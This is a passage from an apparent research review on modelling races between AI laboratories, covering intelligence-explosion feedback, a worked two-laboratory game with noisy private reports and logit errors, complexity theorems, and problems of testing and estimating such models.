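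*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. The historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. If progress depends heavily on large experiments, adding AI researchers will achieve little without more computing power for those experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Better extrapolation from small experiments might make up for a shortage of computing power.

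The feedback seems to be strengthening. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In surveys, technical workers estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview put the figure at about 4. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and people can misjudge their own productivity, but the trend is upward. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that full automation of AI research could produce enough feedback to overcome diminishing returns. The 9 percent estimate comes from a period of partial automation, so it doesn't contradict that argument.

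*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps explain why the effect could change quickly. In its model, better technology lets AI do more research with the same computing power and reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks complement each other, a few that still need people can limit overall progress. AI that excels at nine tasks out of ten may therefore speed up research only moderately, and progress on the tenth could matter more than further progress on the other nine.

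Money creates a slower feedback loop. A leader with better models can earn more and buy more chips, which helps it stay ahead. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still finance most of their spending. Investors who expect the leader to win may give it the money it needs to win, so that expectations and increasing returns reinforce each other. But they may also back a promising laggard.

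### Data that could tell lock-in from catch-up

The most widely reported evidence is the gap between American and Chinese models, and it is hard to interpret. A constant gap in months is consistent with any value of the exponent. A shrinking gap in benchmark scores can also mislead. Suppose the leader fails 10 percent of tasks and the follower fails 20 percent, and later they fail 1 percent and 2 percent. The gap in scores has fallen from ten percentage points to one, but the follower still makes twice as many mistakes. Ord warns more generally that the same progress can look linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another.

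Changes in access to American technology could provide better evidence. If the United States made distillation much harder and Chinese models then lagged by more months, copying had probably been closing the gap. If the lag stayed the same, Chinese developers could probably advance without distillation. Researchers would have to separate the effect of restricting distillation from that of tighter chip controls, which governments might well introduce at the same time.

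AI companies have the data needed to estimate the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. If doubling the staff alone would barely speed up progress, automated researchers would soon run short of computing power, and a leader's advantage would depend mainly on its chips.

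*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the existing data are too weak and that targeted experiments would be more informative. For example, a company could randomly give some teams more AI labour and others more computing power. Ord also wants companies to report their generation times. He shows that returns over a finite period can't reveal whether growth will eventually explode, but good data could still show whether the leader's next generation is arriving sooner than the last one did, and whether its rivals' generations are speeding up at the same rate.

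## Putting the three features in one model, and what it costs

Several recent models of an AI race combine two of the three features. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let capabilities and safety change over time and then hide each firm's progress until deployment, but their firms never make mistakes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has fallible players and a changing gap between them, but both players can see the gap. *Racing to Ruin* comes closest to combining all three, since news travels slowly and a rival may be irrational. But when Fudenberg and Koh add the irrational rival, they hold the danger constant, and the only irrational behavior they model is never stopping.

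A modeller can write down a game with all three features, but solving it, testing it and estimating its parameters are much harder.

### A model of two laboratories

The natural framework is a partially observed stochastic game, in which players see only part of the state. The illustrative example below doesn't come from any published model.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| State | The laboratories' capabilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a safety level, $S$ |
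| Actions | Each laboratory races or pauses |
| Transition | Racing adds $A_i^{\theta}$ to a laboratory's capability, and a share $k$ of that gain lasts into later rounds; $S$ rises by $g$ per round |
| Hazard | If the higher capability exceeds $S$ by $D$, a disaster happens in that round with probability $1-e^{-hD}$ |
| Payoff | $v$ times the laboratory's lead over its rival, minus $L$ if there is a disaster, which ends the race |
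| Private signals | After each round, each laboratory gets its own report on whether its rival raced, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ |
| Beliefs | Each laboratory updates its belief about its rival's capability by Bayes' rule |
| Choice | A laboratory races with probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda x})$, where $x$ is its expected gain from racing; it discounts later rounds by $\delta$ |

Suppose the race lasts two rounds, and both laboratories start at a capability of 1, which is also the safety level. Racing doubles a laboratory's capability ($\theta = 1$), the whole gain lasts ($k = 1$), and safety research makes no progress ($g = 0$). Each unit of lead adds 10 to the payoff, and a disaster subtracts 100. A capability one unit above the safety level brings a 15 percent chance of disaster. Reports are wrong 5 percent of the time, and precision is 0.8. To keep the arithmetic short,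 each laboratory considers only the current round's payoff ($\delta = 0$).

In the first round, each laboratory gets 0 if both pause and −15 if both race. If only one races, it gets −5 and the other gets −25. These payoffs make the game a Stag Hunt. A laboratory whose rival races with probability $q$ gets $15q-5$ more from racing than from pausing. If the laboratories expect each other to pause, the logit rule gives an equilibrium in which each still races by mistake 2.4 percent of the time.

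Suppose laboratory 1 pauses, no disaster happens, and its report indicates that laboratory 2 raced. The probability that the report is right is

$$\mu = \frac{0.024 \times 0.85 \times 0.95}{0.024 \times 0.85 \times 0.95 + 0.976 \times 0.05} \approx 0.28.$$

The factor of 0.85 reflects the 15 percent chance that racing would have caused a disaster, so the absence of a disaster is mild evidence that the rival paused. Even if the report is 95 percent accurate, the alarm is probably false, because mistakes are rarer than wrong reports.

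Laboratory 1 now has to choose again. If its rival did race, laboratory 1 is behind and gains 10 by catching up, whatever the rival does next, since the rival has already created the danger. If the two are still level, racing leaves laboratory 1 about 4.1 worse off, allowing for the chance that the rival has also had a false alarm. Averaged over the two possibilities, racing is worse by only about 0.1, so laboratory 1 races 47 percent of the time. After a reassuring report, it would race 4 percent of the time.

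### Switching the features off

A separate parameter controls each feature. The table shows how often a laboratory races in the second round when both laboratories actually paused in the first.

| Setting | Effect | Chance of racing |
|---|---|---|
| As above | All three features are present | 5.7% |
| $\lambda \to \infty$ | Laboratories always choose their best replies | 0% |
| $\varepsilon = 0$ | Each laboratory knows what its rival did | 2.4% |
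| $k = 0$ | Gains don't last, so every round starts level | 2.4% |

The extra racing comes from false alarms, and in this example it depends on all three features. If laboratories never erred, every alarm would be false, so a rational laboratory would ignore it. If reports were perfect, there would be no false alarms. And a secret advance in the first round wouldn't matter in the second if gains didn't last.

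Switching off two of the three features leaves the kinds of model covered in earlier sections. With exact best replies and perfect reports, the example resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, because once one laboratory gets ahead, the follower does best by racing and the leader by waiting. With perfect reports and no lasting gains, each round is an ordinary quantal response game. With exact best replies and no lasting gains, the example is a repeated game with imperfect monitoring. With all three features switched off and only one round, it is a four-cell payoff table.

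The combined model can also reverse a policy's effect. When two laboratories have both paused, cutting the reports' error rate from 10 to 5 percent raises each laboratory's chance of racing from 4.3 to 5.7 percent. False alarms become rarer, but each one is more credible and provokes a stronger reaction. Perfect reports would lower the chance to 2.4 percent. Setting the growth exponent $\theta$ to 0 leaves all these figures unchanged because they depend only on each laboratory's first step, although the exponent would matter in a longer race.

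### Why ten rounds are harder than two

Players who look ahead have to plan for many more situations. Suppose two players each make one binary choice in each of ten rounds and see everything that happens. Each player has one decision point in the first round, four in the second and 16 in the third, for a total of 349,525 over the ten rounds. A complete plan specifies a choice at every decision point, and the number of possible plans for each player has more than 105,000 digits.

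The model is easier to solve than one would expect from the total. Since the players see everything, a computer can solve the last round first, as a set of separate two-by-two tables, and then work backwards one round at a time. If only the current state matters, there are far fewer tables, only 385 for ten rounds, because the state in the example depends on how often each laboratory has raced and not on the order.

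This shortcut doesn't work when reports are private. By the last round, a laboratory knows its own nine moves and nine reports, but its rival has a different record, so the two may disagree about which table they are playing. Each laboratory has to plan for every private record it might have, again 349,525 over ten rounds. Its best choice for each record depends on what its rival may have seen and on what the rival thinks the laboratory has seen.

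Continuous time avoids counting rounds, but the same rule for the firms' behavior can then allow more than one path. Suppose two firms race whenever they are above or below the safety threshold, but match the threshold's speed when they are exactly on it. When they reach the threshold, they could stay on it or race straight through. Both paths obey the rule, because a speed that lasts for a single instant has no effect. Fudenberg and Koh therefore had to specify which paths were admissible before they could define an equilibrium.

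### What the complexity theorems cover

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that finding a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is PPAD-complete. Chen and Deng soon extended the result to two players. As Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution because of a specific combinatorial principle, and PPAD-complete problems are among the hardest in the class. The more familiar NP-completeness doesn't fit, because much of the difficulty of NP-complete problems seems to come from the possibility that no solution exists, whereas every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

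No known method finds an equilibrium of every such game in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table. This limit concerns the worst case as tables get larger, so a modeller can still solve a four-cell table. Daskalakis and colleagues note that one well-known algorithm for two players appears to be efficient in practice. But the payoff table for the ten-round race would have a row for every possible plan, which is too many to write out, so a modeller would need a more compact description of the game.

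Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are easy to solve even in the worst case. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a model of AI release, uses one. A laboratory first commits to a release policy, which determines how capable a defender and an attacker will be. Those two then race to patch or exploit software vulnerabilities over a fixed number of rounds, both seeing the whole state of the game. Zero-sum payoffs suit this contest, but in a race between laboratories they would leave out the shared danger that gives both sides a reason to hold back.

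Daskalakis and colleagues also question equilibrium as a prediction of behaviour: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." That is a good reason to study players with a limited ability to calculate, but quantal response equilibrium doesn't avoid the problem.

A second theorem deals directly with partial observation. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) study two or more agents who each see only part of a changing state and share a single payoff. The problem is to decide whether any set of plans can achieve a given expected payoff within a fixed number of rounds, smaller than the number of states. They prove that this problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve it in general, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time,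 in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. The same kind of problem can be solved in polynomial time for a single agent who sees the whole state.

The theorem assumes the agents are a team, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to find an equilibrium between rival laboratories. It does show that finding the best pair of plans is extremely hard in general, even when two laboratories want exactly the same thing, such as avoiding a disaster, if they can't share what they observe.

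### Can a model with errors be proved wrong?

The logit rule makes a strong assumption about errors, and a modeller might prefer to let them vary freely. Haile and colleagues proved that quantal response equilibrium would then be untestable in a single game. For any pattern of play in which players choose every option at least occasionally, some distribution of errors, averaging zero for each option, makes that pattern an equilibrium. This remains true if errors must be independent across options, or if they must have the same distribution for each option. The model rules out some patterns only when both restrictions apply.

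In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) illustrate the problem with a choice between two options, worth 1 and 2. Suppose a player overestimates the first option by 2 nine times out of ten and underestimates it by 18 the rest of the time. The errors average zero, but the player picks the worse option 90 percent of the time. A modeller who can choose any such error distribution could explain any amount of racing as a mistake.

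Goeree and colleagues reply that economically sensible restrictions make the theory testable again. Under these restrictions, players choose every option with positive probability, and those probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs. Players also choose an option more often when its expected payoff rises, and choose better options more often than worse ones. The logit rule meets all these conditions.

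Even so, the logit rule excludes few racing frequencies in a one-round race. In the first round of the example, racing is the better option if a rival races more than a third of the time. Two laboratories that behave alike therefore can't both race between 33 and 50 percent of the time, because each would be choosing the better option less than half the time. But every other frequency, from almost never racing to almost always, is consistent with some value of precision. Haile and colleagues likewise warn that the logit rule may exclude little in a symmetric game with two options.

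Haile and colleagues recommend the stronger test of whether one distribution of errors can explain behaviour in several games. They cite one experiment in which a single distribution explained how behaviour changed with payoffs, and another in which a formal test rejected a single distribution. Other studies found that the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience.

The logit rule is also sensitive to how the modeller lists the options. A laboratory that finds racing and pausing equally attractive races half the time. If the modeller splits racing into two nearly identical options, such as starting a training run on Monday or on Tuesday, the same laboratory races two-thirds of the time. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) raises this problem and proposes a more general equilibrium in which errors can be correlated. Allowing correlation is more realistic,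 but it restores some of the freedom that makes quantal response models hard to test.

### Learning the parameters from one race

Experimenters can watch hundreds of pairs play the same game, but the race to superintelligence may happen only once. In the example, false alarms raise the chance of racing from 2.4 to 5.7 percent. A researcher would need to observe more than 200 independent decisions to distinguish those rates reliably, but would see only two in a single two-round race.

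More data on laboratories' choices wouldn't separate their precision from the size of their payoffs. Logit choice depends on precision multiplied by the difference in payoffs, so doubling every payoff and halving the precision leaves behaviour unchanged. A careless laboratory with a great deal at stake would look the same as a careful one with less at stake. To tell them apart, a researcher would need separate evidence about what the laboratories stand to gain or lose.

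*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has a similar difficulty, although its three laboratories are rational and fully informed. It assumes that racing laboratories devote half of their computing power to capability research. This figure determines only the product of two unknowns: how much finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize, and how large that prize is relative to everything else the industry has at stake. To calculate the effect of speed on the odds, the paper also has to assume that the prize is half of the total. If the prize is a quarter instead and nothing else changes, the laboratories devote only 8 percent of their computing power to research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

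### Adding one feature at a time

A modeller can start with a simple game, add one feature, and report which conclusions change. For example, RAND's finding that enough danger makes mutual restraint stable still holds in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model but not in Tan's race to deploy.

How much each feature seems to matter depends on the order in which a modeller adds them. In the two-laboratory example, adding errors first raises the chance of racing from 0 to 2.4 percent, while adding them last raises it from 0 to 5.7 percent. Three features make only eight combinations, so a modeller can report the results for all of them.

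*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* does this for two causes of racing, the contest for the prize and the fact that each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its research adds. In its model, laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between the two risks. If the laboratories already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap, because each cause magnifies the other.

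The paper also reports where its results weaken. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share, averaged over the two orders, falls from 65 to 44 percent, so it is no longer the larger cause. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, devoting half of all computing power to research is not an equilibrium, however strong the contest. But at both levels of danger, racing laboratories move faster than they would under a common limit, so that conclusion is more reliable than any of the percentages.

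Agent-based simulation avoids the search for an equilibrium. The modeller gives each simulated laboratory a rule for forming expectations, such as assuming that its rival will race as often as its past reports suggest, then runs thousands of races and counts the outcomes. The model above has ten parameters, including the number of rounds. Trying three values of each would produce 59,049 combinations, which a computer can handle. The results depend on the rules as well as the parameter values, so sensitivity tests should vary both. A designer who uses language models instead of fixed rules should first check that the language models can keep track of the game, which the small one audited in *Humans Are More Diverse* often couldn't.

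A model also needs to predict data that its author didn't use to fit it. A researcher could estimate the parameters from the versions of Domingos and Han's experiment that capped the risk of a setback at 60 and 90 percent, and predict how people played when the cap was 10 percent. Guessing that people would play as unsafely as in the other two versions would miss by eight percentage points, so a model with all three features would need a smaller error to justify its extra parameters.
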